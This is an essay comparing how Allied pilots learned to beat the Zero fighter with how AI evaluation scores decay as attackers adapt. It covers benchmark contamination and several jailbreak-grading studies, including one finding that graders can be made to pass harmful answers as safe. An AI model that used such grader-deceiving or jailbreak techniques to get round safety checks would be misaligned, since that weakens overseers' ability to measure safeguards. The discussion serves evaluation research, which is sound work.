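# Why the Zero's kill ratio fell, and what that predicts about AI evaluation results once opponents adapt

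## The Zero, its kill ratio and the question for AI evaluation

The Mitsubishi A6M, or Zero, was the Japanese navy's main fighter in the Second World War. It could fly from aircraft carriers or from land. It first saw combat over China in the summer of 1940 and was still in use when the war ended in 1945. Japanese factories built more than 10,000 Zeros. The name comes from the navy's label "Type 0", after the last digit of 2600, the Japanese imperial year for 1940.

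In the popular account, the Zero was close to unbeatable in 1941, and within about a year Allied pilots had learned how to fight it. That history suggests a question about AI evaluation. If a laboratory tests an AI system and reports that it is strong at something or resists misuse, how long does that result stay true as people spend months studying the system?

### A fighter built light

In 1937 the Japanese navy asked Mitsubishi and Nakajima for a carrier fighter that could reach about 310 mph, stay up for six to eight hours at cruising speed, carry two 20 mm cannon and two machine guns, and turn at least as well as the fighter it would replace. Nakajima thought this impossible and pulled out. Jiro Horikoshi, Mitsubishi's chief designer, thought he could meet the requirements if he made the aircraft as light as he could.

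According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Mitsubishi A6M2 Zero*, poor cooperation between Japan's armed services on engine development limited the power available to designers, and the early Zero had only 940 horsepower. Horikoshi therefore had little choice but to save weight. He left out pilot armour and self-sealing fuel tanks, which have a lining that swells to close bullet holes. He also made the wings a lightweight structure in one piece with the fuselage.

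This gave the Zero a range of 1,930 miles and a very tight turn. An aircraft turns tightly when each square foot of wing carries little weight, and no Allied fighter of the time could turn as tightly as a Zero. Few American pilots survived a dogfight alone against a capable Zero pilot, according to Google Arts & Culture's *Mitsubishi A6M Zero Fighter*. The drawback was that a short burst into the fuel tanks could turn the aircraft into a fireball. The controls also grew heavy at high speed, so the Zero handled worst in a fast dive.

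The Zero's design also left little room to add protection later. Mitsubishi eventually added armour and self-sealing tanks, but the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's figures show that weight then rose by 28% and power by only 16%. Weight per horsepower therefore increased by about a tenth.

### Kill ratio, and the usual story

A kill ratio is the number of enemy aircraft shot down for each own aircraft lost in air combat. If Zeros shoot down 24 aircraft in a month and lose 2 of their own in those fights, the Zero's kill ratio for the month is 12 to 1. Seen from the other side, the same fights give 1 to 12, so a kill ratio means nothing until one knows whose it is. One also needs to know where the count of enemy losses came from. It may rest on what pilots claimed after landing, or on losses that the enemy's own records confirm. After the Zero's first air battle, over Chongqing on 13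 September 1940, the pilots of 13 Zeros claimed 27 Chinese fighters and had lost none of their own. (That fight has no kill ratio at all, since nobody can divide by zero.)

In the usual account, the Zero began the Pacific War with a kill ratio of 12 to 1 against slower, heavier Allied aircraft. Allied pilots then switched from trying to out-turn it to diving attacks, which brought them to roughly equal terms by the middle of 1942, and from 1943 the Zero lost heavily. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Adding a ZERO to Navy Know-How Equals Victory* (2014) repeats the 12 to 1 figure without exact dates or a method of counting. MiGFlug's *A6M Zero Combat Record*, a page on a commercial aviation site, reports that the ratio inverted from 1943 and was roughly 0.5 to 1 for the whole war. Not everyone accepts the opening figure, and one reader wrote to HistoryNet that a fair analysis of kill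 ratios would show that the Zero was obsolete by the spring of 1942.

### Evaluations, static and adaptive

In an AI evaluation, a tester gives an AI system tasks, or attacks it, under stated conditions and scores how it behaves. Some evaluations measure capability, such as how many programming problems a model can solve or how often it wins at a game. Others measure safety, often by testing the system's safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitors meant to stop it from giving harmful help or obeying a hostile instruction.

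A static test uses attacks or opponents that the tester chose in advance. A safety tester might write 200 harmful requests, send each one once, and count the refusals. Capability tests often have the same form, with tasks in place of opponents. For example, SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard test of programming skill after its release in 2024, has 500 tasks that don't change in response to how the model handles earlier ones. Each task began as a real problem reported in one of 12 open-source projects written in Python. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the test, describes the steps in *SWE-bench Verified*. The model receives the project's code and a description of the problem, then looks through the code and makes its changes. The tester then runs unit tests, small programs that check whether the code does what it should, and the model gets credit if they pass.

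In an adaptive test, the attacker studies the system and changes approach in response. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a harmless example. To find out whether models had memorised the benchmark's answers, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description and correct fix for each task and had it question three other models, with 15 turns per task. After each turn, another model judged how much task-specific detail the questioned model had revealed, and GPT-5 could then change its wording or strategy. Some of the questioned models recited fixes almost word for word.

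The score from an adaptive test depends on how hard the attacker tried. Fifteen turns might find what one turn would miss, and 1,500 might find more, so a report that an attack failed is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. A static test hides this dependence because the attacker's effort all goes into writing the list of attacks before the test begins.

### The comparison

The proposed comparison between the Zero and an AI system is that each stays the same while its opponents learn, and its measured advantage falls.

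A system is fixed if its design, or its trained weights and safeguards, stay the same while its opponents change. (Weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model responds.) The Zero was only loosely fixed, since Mitsubishi kept modifying it. A model whose weights anyone can download is fixed much more strictly, because the last person to attack a given copy faces exactly the same numbers as the first.

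The opponents are Allied pilots in the Zero's case and, in AI evaluation, people or other AI systems trying to beat a game-playing program or get past a safeguard. Learning includes both finding a weakness and telling others about it. *The Japanese “Zero” Fighter* (1942), an intelligence summary that the US Navy's magazine, All Hands, had printed by November 1942, let pilots read about the Zero before they met one. "Advantage" is whatever the test measured: a fighter's kill ratio, a game-playing program's share of games won, or the share of attacks that fail against a safeguard.

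The advantage of system S over opponents O can be written as A(S, O). A test on release day measures A(S, O₀), where O₀ stands for opponents who know nothing special about the system. The comparison with the Zero predicts that A(S, Oₜ), the advantage over opponents at time t, will fall as they learn, even though S has not changed.

A static test therefore cannot detect the fall. Repeating it a year later on the same system, with the same attacks and settings, measures A(S, O₀) again and will give much the same score, however many new attacks people have found since.

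### Two other ways for a result to age

Results go out of date when opponents adapt, as they did to the Zero, but also when the test stops measuring well or people start using the system under different conditions. These three causes need to be distinguished from the start because each leaves the assessor with an old number that no longer describes the system, but each needs a different fix.

SWE-bench Verified is a well-documented case of a test losing its usefulness. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed an earlier version and removed faulty problems. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and gave two reasons.

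One was that many of the remaining problems were faulty too. OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 problems that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. The tests for one task require a function named `get_annotation`, a name not given in the problem description, so a working fix that uses any other name fails.

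The other reason was that the answers had leaked into training data. The projects are public, and AI developers train models on public code. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks. Epoch AI cuts off network access during the test and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human solution, but neither precaution helps if the model saw the solution in training.

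Later scores are hard to reconcile with the audit. The 82 faulty problems make up about 16% of the 500. If they were close to impossible to solve from the description alone, as OpenAI judged, a model working only from the descriptions should not score much above 84%. Yet on 1 September 2026 the top score in *SWE-bench Verified*, a ranking by the model-testing company Vals AI, was 97%, and six more models scored 95% or higher. A score of 97% means 15 failures, so the leading model must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty problems. Newer models may have become very good at guessing what a project's maintainers would have wanted, or they may remember the fixes. We can't tell which from the score, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because results have clustered at the top.

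Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The group has also begun a wider audit of benchmarks, which Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* in October. Replacing a worn-out test is not simple. OpenAI recommended a successor in February, but by July OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the tasks in that successor, SWE-Bench Pro, were broken. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants every leaderboard to include an audit trail, with checks for leaked answers and a second score on a cleaner set of tasks.

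This resembles the Zero's story in that something fixed met something that learned, but here the test was fixed and the systems being tested changed. The scores also rose as they lost their meaning, whereas the Zero's kill ratio fell. A test whose scores have lost their meaning leads people to misjudge what a model can do, but it doesn't make the model weaker against any opponent.

Conditions of use can change even when the model, the test and any opponents stay the same. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold (the software that lets a model run commands and see the output), its computing environment and its limits on how much text a model could process. When it reran key models, their scores improved significantly. The earlier scores, though accurate for the old set-up, were too low for the new one.

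Moving from test to workplace is a bigger change of the same kind. METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review pull requests (PRs, or proposed code changes) that the automatic grader had marked as correct. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would not have merged many of them. Code that passes the unit tests may still not satisfy the person who has to look after it.

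The conditions the Zero fought in also changed. Late in 1943, Japanese naval staff at Rabaul, a major base in the South Pacific, discussed protecting the aircraft against bullets, because Japan was now on the defensive and no longer needed such extreme range. The original design had given up armour for range, which suited a different job. This change had little to do with what Allied pilots had learned about the Zero, but both were happening at once, so a kill ratio for 1943 combines their effects.

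### What an assessor has to find out

To judge from the Zero's record how long an AI result will last, we need to answer several questions in order, because a wrong starting figure would make the later answers unreliable.

1. Was the Zero ever ahead by 12 to 1, and on whose count?
2. How did Allied pilots find its weaknesses, and how quickly did the knowledge spread?
3. How much of the later fall came from that knowledge, and how much from stronger American aircraft, greater numbers and the loss of experienced Japanese pilots?
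4. What happened to game-playing AI systems once opponents had studied them?
5. What happened to the safeguards on AI models once attackers adapted?
6. Which assumptions that hold for an aircraft fail for a system that learned its behaviour from data?
7. How long, then, should a given result hold, and when should someone test again?

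## Checking the starting figure: was the Zero ever ahead by 12 to 1?

The Zero probably never held a 12 to 1 kill ratio over a whole campaign. Writers who repeat the figure disagree about when the Zero achieved it and against which opponents. Tallies based on both sides' loss records show the Zero roughly even with the main American carrier fighter of 1942. It did much better against some other Allied fighters, but those ratios were closer to 3 or 6 to 1 than to 12 to 1.

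### Where the figure comes from

Sources apply the 12 to 1 ratio to different periods and opponents, and the same figure is unlikely to be right for all of them. Cartwright's *How did the Allies overcome the Zero Fighter?* applies it to fighting against the Chinese in 1940 and treats it as a rumour that reached the Americans before they entered the war. Military Machine's *A6M Zero* applies it to the first six months of the Pacific War, and a Flickr photograph caption, *Mitsubishi A6M5 Zero*, applies it to New Guinea in 1942. The National Interest's *Imperial Japan’s Mitsubishi A6M Zero Deserved Its Fearsome Reputation* says the Zero achieved it against "inferior early-war American aircraft".

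The sources traced here don't lead back to a wartime document that gives a period, a list of opponents and a method of counting for the 12 to 1 ratio. *Debunking the myth* (Lane, 2011) says the Zero entered the Pacific fight with a ratio better than 12 to 1. It cites books for many of its other figures but none for this one. The Naval History and Heritage Command's page also repeats the ratio, and its sources include *Fighter Tactics* (Parsons, 1993), an article from the navy's aviation magazine. The archived text of that article doesn't contain the ratio. It says only that the Zero swept away nearly all opposition over China and had almost complete superiority over US Army fighters early in the Pacific War. Some later accounts cite *Air Combat Manoeuvres* (Thompson and Smith, 2008), a book on air fighting for users of flight simulators.

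Tallies of the Chinese aircraft that Zeros shot down in their first year in China range from 99 to 266. For the ratio to have been 12 to 1, about 8 Zeros would have to have been lost in air combat on the low tally, or about 22 on the high one.

### Chongqing and the habit of overclaiming

The Zero's first air battle, over Chongqing, is a good place to see how such numbers grow. Lane reports that a small number of authors put the actual Chinese losses at 13, in which case the Japanese pilots' 27 claims were about twice too high. He adds that the 27 may include two fighters that flew into a mountain while trying to escape, and others whose pilots baled out without being hit. (The Flickr caption has the Zeros finishing off all 27 in three minutes. Other accounts have the fight lasting half an hour.)

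The opposition was also weak. The Chinese were flying Soviet I-15 biplanes and I-16s, a type that first flew in 1933, and they had no radios to warn each other. Joseph Horodyski describes many of the aircraft that Zeros met over China as "antiquated biplanes". The Zeros still won, and Lane notes that all accounts agree the Chinese stopped sending fighters up afterwards. But an American pilot in a newer aircraft could learn very little from a ratio based on that battle.

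Pilots can overclaim, meaning they report more enemy aircraft shot down than the enemy lost, without lying. Two pilots may fire at the same aircraft and each claim it. Another may claim a target that dived away trailing smoke because he had no time to watch whether it crashed. In his HistoryNet reply to the reader who called the Zero obsolete, Jon Guttman wrote that the ratios credited to Zero pilots were exaggerated "even in their heyday", and that some American ratios were too.

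In two fights between Spitfires and Zeros near Darwin in March 1943, both sides claimed more aircraft than the other side lost, according to a post in the forum thread *Spitfire mk VB/Seafire vs Zero*. On 2 March the Spitfire pilots claimed two Zeros and a "Kate" bomber, and the Japanese claimed P-39s and Buffaloes. Neither side lost an aircraft, and no Kates, P-39s or Buffaloes were there. On 15 March the Spitfire pilots claimed nine aircraft and lost four, while the Japanese claimed eight and lost one Zero. For that second fight, the Spitfire pilots' claims give a ratio of 9 to 4 in their favour, the Japanese claims give 8 to 1 in favour of the Zeros and the bombers they were escorting, and the two sides' loss records give 4 to 1 in favour of the Japanese.

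Adding up official credits does not give the number of aircraft destroyed, as the U.S. Air Force's *World War II Aerial Victory Credits* explains. The US Army Air Forces gave every member of a night-fighter crew a full credit for each aircraft the crew destroyed.

### The US Navy's count

The most detailed American figures come from a report of June 1946. Lieutenant Commander Stuart Barber and about 30 others in naval intelligence compiled it from about 48,300 punched cards, each covering one squadron on one mission. The Naval Historical Center's *Comments and Corrections on the CD-ROM Version of Naval Aviation Combat Statistics* reprints the report with an account of how Barber's team made it.

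One of its tables, *Aerial Combat Data, Monthly*, shows that carrier aircraft claimed 384 Japanese aircraft in air combat in 1941-42 and lost 114, a ratio of 3.4 to 1 in the Americans' favour. Land-based Navy and Marine aircraft claimed 476 and lost 152, or 3.1 to 1. In June 1942, the month of the Battle of Midway, carrier aircraft claimed 69 and lost 41, or 1.7 to 1, while land-based aircraft claimed 21 and lost 39, which put the Japanese ahead by about 1.9 to 1. The most lopsided month was February 1942, when six land-based aircraft met the enemy, claimed one Japanese aircraft and were all lost.

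Ratios based on such small numbers fluctuate easily. According to the notes to the table, some of the monthly swings are due to chance, and squadrons sometimes reported losses late, which can make a quiet month after a busy one look worse than it was.

All the enemy losses in the table are claims. A squadron's own intelligence officer and commander decided whether a Japanese aircraft counted as destroyed, and higher commands rarely reduced the number. From early 1944, the written rules required somebody to see the aircraft crash, break up in the air, be enveloped in flames or come down on friendly territory, or to see the whole crew bale out. Barber's team left out aircraft that were only "probably destroyed" and believed that the overall overstatement was fairly low. But they conceded that reports from early in the war "may often have overstated enemy losses", and that Japanese evidence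 pointed to overstatement as late as the raids on Rabaul in early 1944.

Errors in the other direction made the American ratio look worse than it was. Early American loss reports tended to list combat or enemy aircraft as the cause when nobody knew why an aircraft had failed to return.

The table alone cannot show whether the Zero was ever ahead by 12 to 1. It covers every type of Japanese aircraft, so a slow bomber counts the same as a Zero. It also leaves out US Army, British and Dutch fighters, against which the Zero may have done best.

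### Wildcats against Zeros

Most American carrier and Marine fighter squadrons flew the Grumman F4F Wildcat in 1942. According to *Notes to Tables 19, 20, 21*, from the same Navy report, carrier Wildcats claimed 173 bombers and 112 fighters that year and lost 43 planes to enemy aircraft. That makes 285 claims and a ratio of 6.6 to 1.

For a comparison with the Zero, the bombers have to come out:

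112 ÷ 43 = 2.6

The 112 are still claims. Suppose, purely as an assumption, that they were 2.5 times too high. Then about 45 Japanese fighters really went down, and

45 ÷ 43 ≈ 1.0

So a Wildcat ratio of 6.6 to 1 and one of about 1 to 1 can describe the same year of fighting. The lower ratio depends on the assumed factor of 2.5. It would be 1.2 to 1 with the factor of about 2.1 from Chongqing, and 0.7 to 1 with a factor of 3.5.

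Two smaller corrections would change the Wildcat's ratio against fighters. Gunners in Japanese bombers shot down some of the 43 Wildcats, and excluding those losses would raise the ratio. Excluding the floatplanes, trainers and unidentified single-engined aircraft that the Navy counted as "fighters" would lower it. Pilots had identified about 90% of the aircraft in this category as single-engined fighters, but they often mistook one type for another.

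No reasonable adjustment produces a 12 to 1 ratio in the Zero's favor. Even if Zeros had shot down all 43 Wildcats, fewer than four Zeros could have been shot down in return, so at least 108 of the 112 fighter claims would have to be false.

A two-sided count takes each side's losses from that side's own records, which avoids guessing at the factor. The historian John B. Lundstrom made such a count for the American carrier squadrons. *First Team* (Lundstrom, 2005; first published in 1984) uses American and Japanese sources to reconstruct the fighting up to Midway, and a later book covers the Guadalcanal campaign, which began in August 1942. Pacific Wrecks, a site that documents wartime aircraft, summarises the later book as finding that the Zero and the Wildcat "effectively fought to a draw" in fights between the two types over Guadalcanal.

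Military History Now's *Wildcat vs Zero* (2021) gives figures that fit this verdict. It lists losses of 14 Zeros and 10 Wildcats in the Battle of the Coral Sea, from 4 to 8 May 1942. For 7 August to 15 November it lists 72 Zeros and 70 Wildcats, and for the carrier battles in that period, 43 Zeros and 31 Wildcats. The article doesn't make clear whether the carrier battle losses are included in the 72 and 70. If they are, the totals are 86 Zeros and 80 Wildcats, a ratio of 1.1 to 1 in the Wildcat's favor. If they aren't, the totals are 129 and 111, a ratio of 1.2 to 1.

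The same article then states that by February 1943 Wildcats had shot down 5.9 Zeros for each Wildcat lost, rising eventually to 6.9. These ratios almost certainly come from the Navy's tables, which count claims against all types of aircraft, not only Zeros. In 1941-42 all Wildcats, on carriers and on land, claimed 715 aircraft and lost 122, a ratio of 5.9, but 360 of those 715 were bombers. For the whole war, including the later FM version of the Wildcat, they claimed 1,327 and lost 191, a ratio of 6.9. Pacific Wrecks similarly warns that a 5 to 1 ratio for the Wildcat reflects inflated claims and the inclusion of bombers and seaplanes.

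### The Zero's other opponents

The Wildcat did better against the Zero than most Allied fighters. In *Prior 1943*, an aviation forum thread, tomo pauk collected two-sided counts that another member, JoeB, had compiled from published books. The counts are second-hand and some are very small, but they are the widest comparison available. The ratio here is given from the Zero's side.

| Allied fighter | Zeros lost | Allied fighters lost | Zero's kill ratio |
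|---|---|---|---|
| Wildcat, 1942 | about 100 | about 100 | about 1 |
| P-39 and P-40, 1942 | not given | not given | about 2 to 3 |
| Buffalo, eight combats | 4 | 15.5 | 3.9 |
| Dutch Hawks and CW-21s, 3 February 1942 | 3 | 17 | 5.7 |
| Hurricane, 1942 | 6 | 35 | 5.8 |

We can also check the assumed overclaiming factor of 2.5 against the Wildcat row. The Navy's tables list 355 fighters claimed by Wildcat pilots in 1941-42, but those pilots shot down only about 100 Zeros. The factor could therefore have been as high as 3.5, though some of the 355 were floatplanes and other types.

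Single days could be far more one-sided than these totals, and some could yield a ratio of 12 to 1 or higher. Anti-aircraft fire may have brought down one or more of the three Zeros lost in the Dutch fight. If it brought down two, the Zero's ratio that day was 17 to 1. Lane describes two accounts of the Japanese raids on Ceylon in April 1942 that differ even more. In one, a Japanese account, Zero pilots claimed 27 British aircraft for one Zero lost. In the other, the British shot down 33 Japanese bombers and fighters and lost 30 fighters, which puts the Japanese slightly behind. The two accounts give similar figures for British losses, so almost all of the difference is in Japanese losses.

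Another poster in the forum thread remembered JoeB's total for 1942 as about 150 Zeros lost for "well over a thousand" Allied fighters. That would be 7 to 1 or somewhat more, but the poster wasn't sure of the number, and the separate counts come to far fewer than a thousand.

This changes what later sections have to explain. The popular account of the decline starts with a figure of unknown origin, perhaps from claims against Chinese biplanes, and ends with rough equality against American fighters. Switching from the first kind of count to the second would show a large fall even if no Allied pilot had learned anything. In these counts, the Zero had no clear lead over the Wildcat even in May 1942, though it did have a lead over Hurricanes and P-40s that it could later lose.

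### When an AI grader overclaims

Tests of AI safeguards have a similar problem. An attacker sends a model harmful requests, often using a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around the model's safeguards). A grader, usually another model or a simple program, then decides which attacks worked. The share that worked is the attack success rate. If the grader treats every non-refusal as a success, it will count answers that are vague, wrong or nonsense.

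Souly, Lu, Bowen and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, came across the problem when they tried to reproduce an earlier result. Other researchers had reported that translating forbidden requests into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4's safeguards 43% of the time. The answers turned out to be much less useful than that number suggested. Souly and colleagues therefore built a grader that first checks whether the model refused, and then rates the answer from 1 to 5 for how specific it is and from 1 to 5 for how convincing. A refusal scores 0. Any other answer scores

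(specific + convincing − 2) ÷ 8

An answer that rates 1 for specificity and 3 for being convincing scores 0.25, but a grader that looks only for refusals would count it as a full success. Compared with human judgments, the older methods greatly overstated how well jailbreaks worked, partly because jailbreaks that got past a model's safety training also tended to make the model less capable.

*The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić et al., 2025) later measured that loss more directly, using questions with known answers because it is hard to check whether instructions for a weapon would work. Nikolić and colleagues trained models to refuse mathematics problems, tried existing jailbreaks on them, and marked the solutions. All the jailbreaks got past the refusals, but some greatly reduced the accuracy of the answers, by up to 92%. A grader that counted only compliance would have scored those attacks as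 highly successful.

Graders also miss successful attacks. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras et al., 2025) found that changing the style of harmful answers could raise the share a grader wrongly passed as safe by 24 percentage points. When the answers were altered to deceive the graders, some graders passed every harmful answer. This error makes the safeguard look more effective than it is, the opposite of the error in the Scots Gaelic case. Graders in capability tests can also overstate success, as METR's comparison with project maintainers showed.

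The correction is simple if someone reads a sample of the answers. Let r be the success rate that the grader reports, p the share of its reported successes that really were successes, and q the share of its reported failures that were successes too. Then

true success rate = rp + (1 − r)q

In an invented example, the grader marks 60% of attacks as successful. Human readers find that 40% of the reported successes and 5% of the reported failures gave real help, so the true rate is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.26. Replacing the grader with an accurate one between two tests would lower the measured rate from 60% to 26%, and the safeguard would seem to have improved even though neither it nor the attackers had changed.

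### What to check in any baseline

Checking a kill ratio starts with identifying the opponent, as the Brewster Buffalo shows more clearly than the Zero. Guttman notes that Finnish pilots, flying a lightened export version, received credit for 496 Soviet aircraft for 19 losses, or 26 to 1. Land-based Buffaloes of the US Navy and Marines claimed 10 aircraft over the whole war and lost 14. The design was much the same, but the pilots and opponents were different. The success rate of attacks on a model is just as specific to the attackers. If they used a list of old jailbreaks, the model was tested against an outdated opponent, like a Polikarpov biplane.

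The reliability of a count also depends on who made it and whether they had a second record to check against. Barber's report was careful work, but a Navy reviewer in 1946 complained that his team had compiled it "for Navy propaganda purposes", and the intelligence office ordered the destruction of all but a handful of copies. A laboratory that grades attacks on its own safeguard has an interest in a low success rate, and researchers who grade an attack they invented have an interest in a high one. These interests can bias the result even if nobody cheats, because somebody has to decide the doubtful cases. An assessor should ask for the grading rule and a sample of graded answers that outsiders can read.

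Finally, even an accurate count leaves things out. Pacific Wrecks points out that a Wildcat pilot was much more likely than a Zero pilot to survive being shot down, so losing one Zero for each Wildcat was a bad exchange for Japan. Attack test results often leave out the number of tries per request. If each try has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who tries every request ten times will succeed at least once on about 40% of them (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Two teams could therefore both count correctly and still report 5% and 40% for the same safeguard.

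## How Allied pilots learned to fight the Zero

The Zero could out-turn every Allied fighter at low speed, but it lost much of that advantage by about 300 mph. Most of the advice Allied pilots eventually received followed from this. They were told to avoid slow turning fights, attack from above and keep going after one pass. If a Zero got behind them, they were to dive until they were going fast, then roll hard to the right.

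### Why speed helped

An aircraft has to roll before it can turn, because its wings pull it round only when they are tilted. The pilot rolls it with the ailerons, hinged panels at the back of the wings. A Zero pilot moved them by muscle alone, and the force needed grows roughly with the square of the airspeed. The same movement therefore takes about six times as much force at 250 knots (288 mph) as at 100 knots. The unusually large ailerons that Mitsubishi gave the Zero let it roll very quickly at low speed, but they also made the stick very hard to move when the aircraft was flying fast.

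Lieutenant Commander Eddie Sanders, a US Navy test pilot, tested how well the Zero rolled in a captured aircraft in September 1942. At 200 knots a full roll took him 5.4 seconds, or about 67 degrees a second, slightly slower than a Wildcat. Between 230 and 250 knots the ailerons would "practically freeze up", and rolling right took more force than rolling left. A poster in the forum thread *Corsair vs Zero*, whose father flew the same aircraft, has transcribed Sanders's report.

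Sanders also found that the Zero's engine cut out when he pushed the nose down sharply. Its carburettor regulated fuel with a float, which stopped working properly when the manoeuvre lifted the fuel off the bottom of the float chamber. The Wildcat didn't have this fault.

Wildcat pilots could escape a Zero by diving. In a technical brief of 4 November 1942, the Navy rated the two fighters equal in a dive, except that the Zero's engine cut out at the start. This let the Wildcat pilot gain distance, then turn at a speed where the Zero couldn't roll quickly enough to follow. Some other American fighters had a larger advantage. When Army pilots tested the captured Zero against a twin-engined P-38F, the Zero was more manoeuvrable below 300 mph, but above that speed, at 5,000 feet, the P-38 could out-turn and out-dive it.

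Height helped because a pilot could dive to gain speed. John "Jimmy" Thach commanded a Navy fighter squadron near San Diego. In the U.S. Naval Institute's *Butch O'Hare and Thach Weave* (1992), he recalled that when two equal aircraft met in practice fights, the one that started higher could generally get behind the other and stay there. A pilot diving on a Zero could fire once and use his speed to leave before the Zero pilot could draw him into a slow fight.

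The Zero kept its strengths even after Allied pilots learned how to fight it. In October 1944, American pilots flew a later model at a conference in Maryland and concluded that it was still a "dangerous airplane to dogfight at slow speeds", according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Captured Zero Fighters Yielded Intelligence for Allies* (2014).

### Chennault's warnings

Claire Chennault, a retired US Army captain who advised the Chinese government on air defence, reported on the Zero in 1940. Analysts at the US War Department dismissed his report as "arrant nonsense" because they thought the aircraft he described was aerodynamically impossible.

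Chennault went on to lead the American Volunteer Group, or Flying Tigers, American pilots who flew P-40s for China. According to *Fighter Tactics*, he taught them to dive, shoot and leave, because diving was the P-40's one significant advantage. He also set up an early-warning network that gave them time to climb above an incoming raid. The Royal Air Force, which defended Rangoon alongside the Flying Tigers, threatened to court-martial any pilot seen "diving away" from a fight. Its pilots fought at close range in their Hurricanes and Buffaloes and suffered far greater losses.

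This is only a rough natural experiment, because the two groups used different tactics in the same place but also flew different aircraft. Their opponents also weren't Zeros. The Flying Tigers first fought on 20 December 1941 and, as the poster in *Corsair vs Zero* points out, met only Japanese Army fighters. One of these, the Ki-43, was light and nimble, much like the Zero. Chennault's results therefore support diving attacks against that kind of fighter, but only indirectly against the Zero.

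### Thach's matchsticks

Thach began working out how to fight the Zero after reading an intelligence report from China. *Fighter Tactics* identifies it as the Fleet Air Tactical Unit Bulletin of 22 September 1941, but Thach remembered reading a report in the spring and working out his answer in the summer. Both accounts may be partly right, since the September bulletin confirmed reports that had been arriving since late 1940. Either way, he started before Pearl Harbor, when no American squadron had yet fought a Zero.

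Thach remembered a report that the new fighter could climb more than 5,000 feet a minute. The Navy later measured the captured Zero's climb at 2,750 feet a minute at sea level. Even if that measurement was somewhat low, Thach was preparing for a fighter that climbed far better than the real one. The error did no harm, because a tactic that would work against the exaggerated Zero should also work against the real one.

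Thach worked at his dining table in the evenings, using kitchen matches to represent aircraft, and tested his ideas in the air the next morning. He first changed the formation. Fighters normally flew in threes, and if the leader turned sharply, the pilot on the inside might slide into the third aircraft. Thach dropped the third aircraft and made two pairs his basic unit. He used this formation to develop the manoeuvre now known as the Thach Weave.

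1. The two pairs fly side by side, as far apart as the width of the tightest circle they can fly. Each pair watches the sky behind the other.
2. A Zero comes in behind the left-hand pair. Its pilot aims ahead of his target, at the point it will reach if it keeps flying straight.
3. The right-hand pair waits until the Zero is almost within firing range and then turns sharply left, towards the other pair.
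4. The left-hand pair sees the turn, knows that an attacker is close behind, and turns sharply right. Nobody needs a radio.
5. The Zero pilot's aim is now wrong. If he follows his target round, he meets the right-hand pair almost head-on. If he pulls out, they get a shot at him from the side.
6. The pairs cross, draw apart on opposite sides and are ready to do it again.

The Zero's tight turn is little use against the weave because following its target brings the Zero in front of the other pair's guns. Two single aircraft can also fly the weave.

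Thach had no Zeros to practise against, so he led four aircraft with their throttles marked to keep them at or below half power. Edward "Butch" O'Hare, one of his best pilots, attacked with four at full power. O'Hare reported that whichever way he came in, one of the half-throttle aircraft had its nose towards him. He knew what the defenders were going to do, but the timing of their turn still surprised him. The trial was a good test against superior speed and climb, but a weaker one against the Zero's tight turns, because O'Hare's aircraft had the same wings as Thach's.

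### First use at Midway

Thach first used the weave in combat on 4 June 1942, at the Battle of Midway. It nearly failed because one of his pilots didn't know it, as he admits in his account, published by the U.S. Naval Institute. He had wanted eight fighters, two full units of four, to escort 12 slow torpedo bombers, but he got only six. He kept four together and put the other two close behind the bombers.

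About 20 Zeros attacked. They immediately shot down one of the four, leaving Thach, his wingman Ensign Dibb, and Lieutenant Macomber. Macomber was flying too close to Thach for the weave to work. Thach radioed him to move out, but Macomber's radio was dead. Macomber had fought Zeros at the Coral Sea with another squadron, had joined Thach's just before the battle, and had never practised the weave. Thach had assumed that his second-in-command, Donald Lovelace, had briefed the new arrivals, but Lovelace had died in a landing accident on 30 May. Thach had also told everyone at the last briefing to stick together. He meant that nobody should go off alone, but Macomber probably thought he meant a tight formation.

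Thach then told Dibb to pretend he was leading a pair and move out far enough to weave. Dibb soon reported a Zero on his tail and turned towards Thach, who met the Zero head-on and shot it down. The three Americans fought for about 15 minutes. Near the end the attacks slackened, and all three got home.

Most of the torpedo bombers were lost despite the weave. In an interview that August, Thach described his tactics as "always purely defensive". On the evening of the battle, he had attributed his pilots' survival to poor Japanese shooting, mistakes by some Zero pilots, and his own side's better marksmanship and teamwork. He wanted a new fighter that could at least out-climb and outrun the Zero. Lieutenant Commander James Flatley, who had fought at the Coral Sea, thought the Wildcat was "more than a match for the enemy" if pilots handled it properly. The Naval History and Heritage Command's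 *Midway Tactical Lessons* (2013) includes both opinions.

### How the lessons spread

Before the war, Thach had recommended his formation to every squadron. The admiral in charge of the fleet's carrier aircraft thought it too radical to impose and allowed it only in Thach's own squadron. A few other squadrons dropped the third aircraft anyway, but they didn't adopt the weave. Flatley and Thach agreed to compare formations, with Flatley trying six aircraft and Thach four. Flatley found that the extra two got lost. He wrote to Thach that only four worked, and that he was calling the manoeuvre the Thach Weave.

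After Midway, Thach spent part of his leave rewriting the fighter section of the fleet's manual for carrier aircraft. He replaced three-plane formations with pairs and fours and added sketches of the weave. He later taught tactics at the Navy's Operational Training Command and made films for new pilots, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Thach, John S. (Jimmie), Adm., USN (Ret.)*. Inventing the weave had taken Thach a few months at most, but more than six months passed between O'Hare's mock attacks and the new manual. Most of the delay came from getting pilots outside the one squadron that knew the weave to use it.

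Information about the Zero had also spread poorly. At the Battle of the Coral Sea in May 1942, some Navy pilots thought the Zeros they were fighting were German Messerschmitts.

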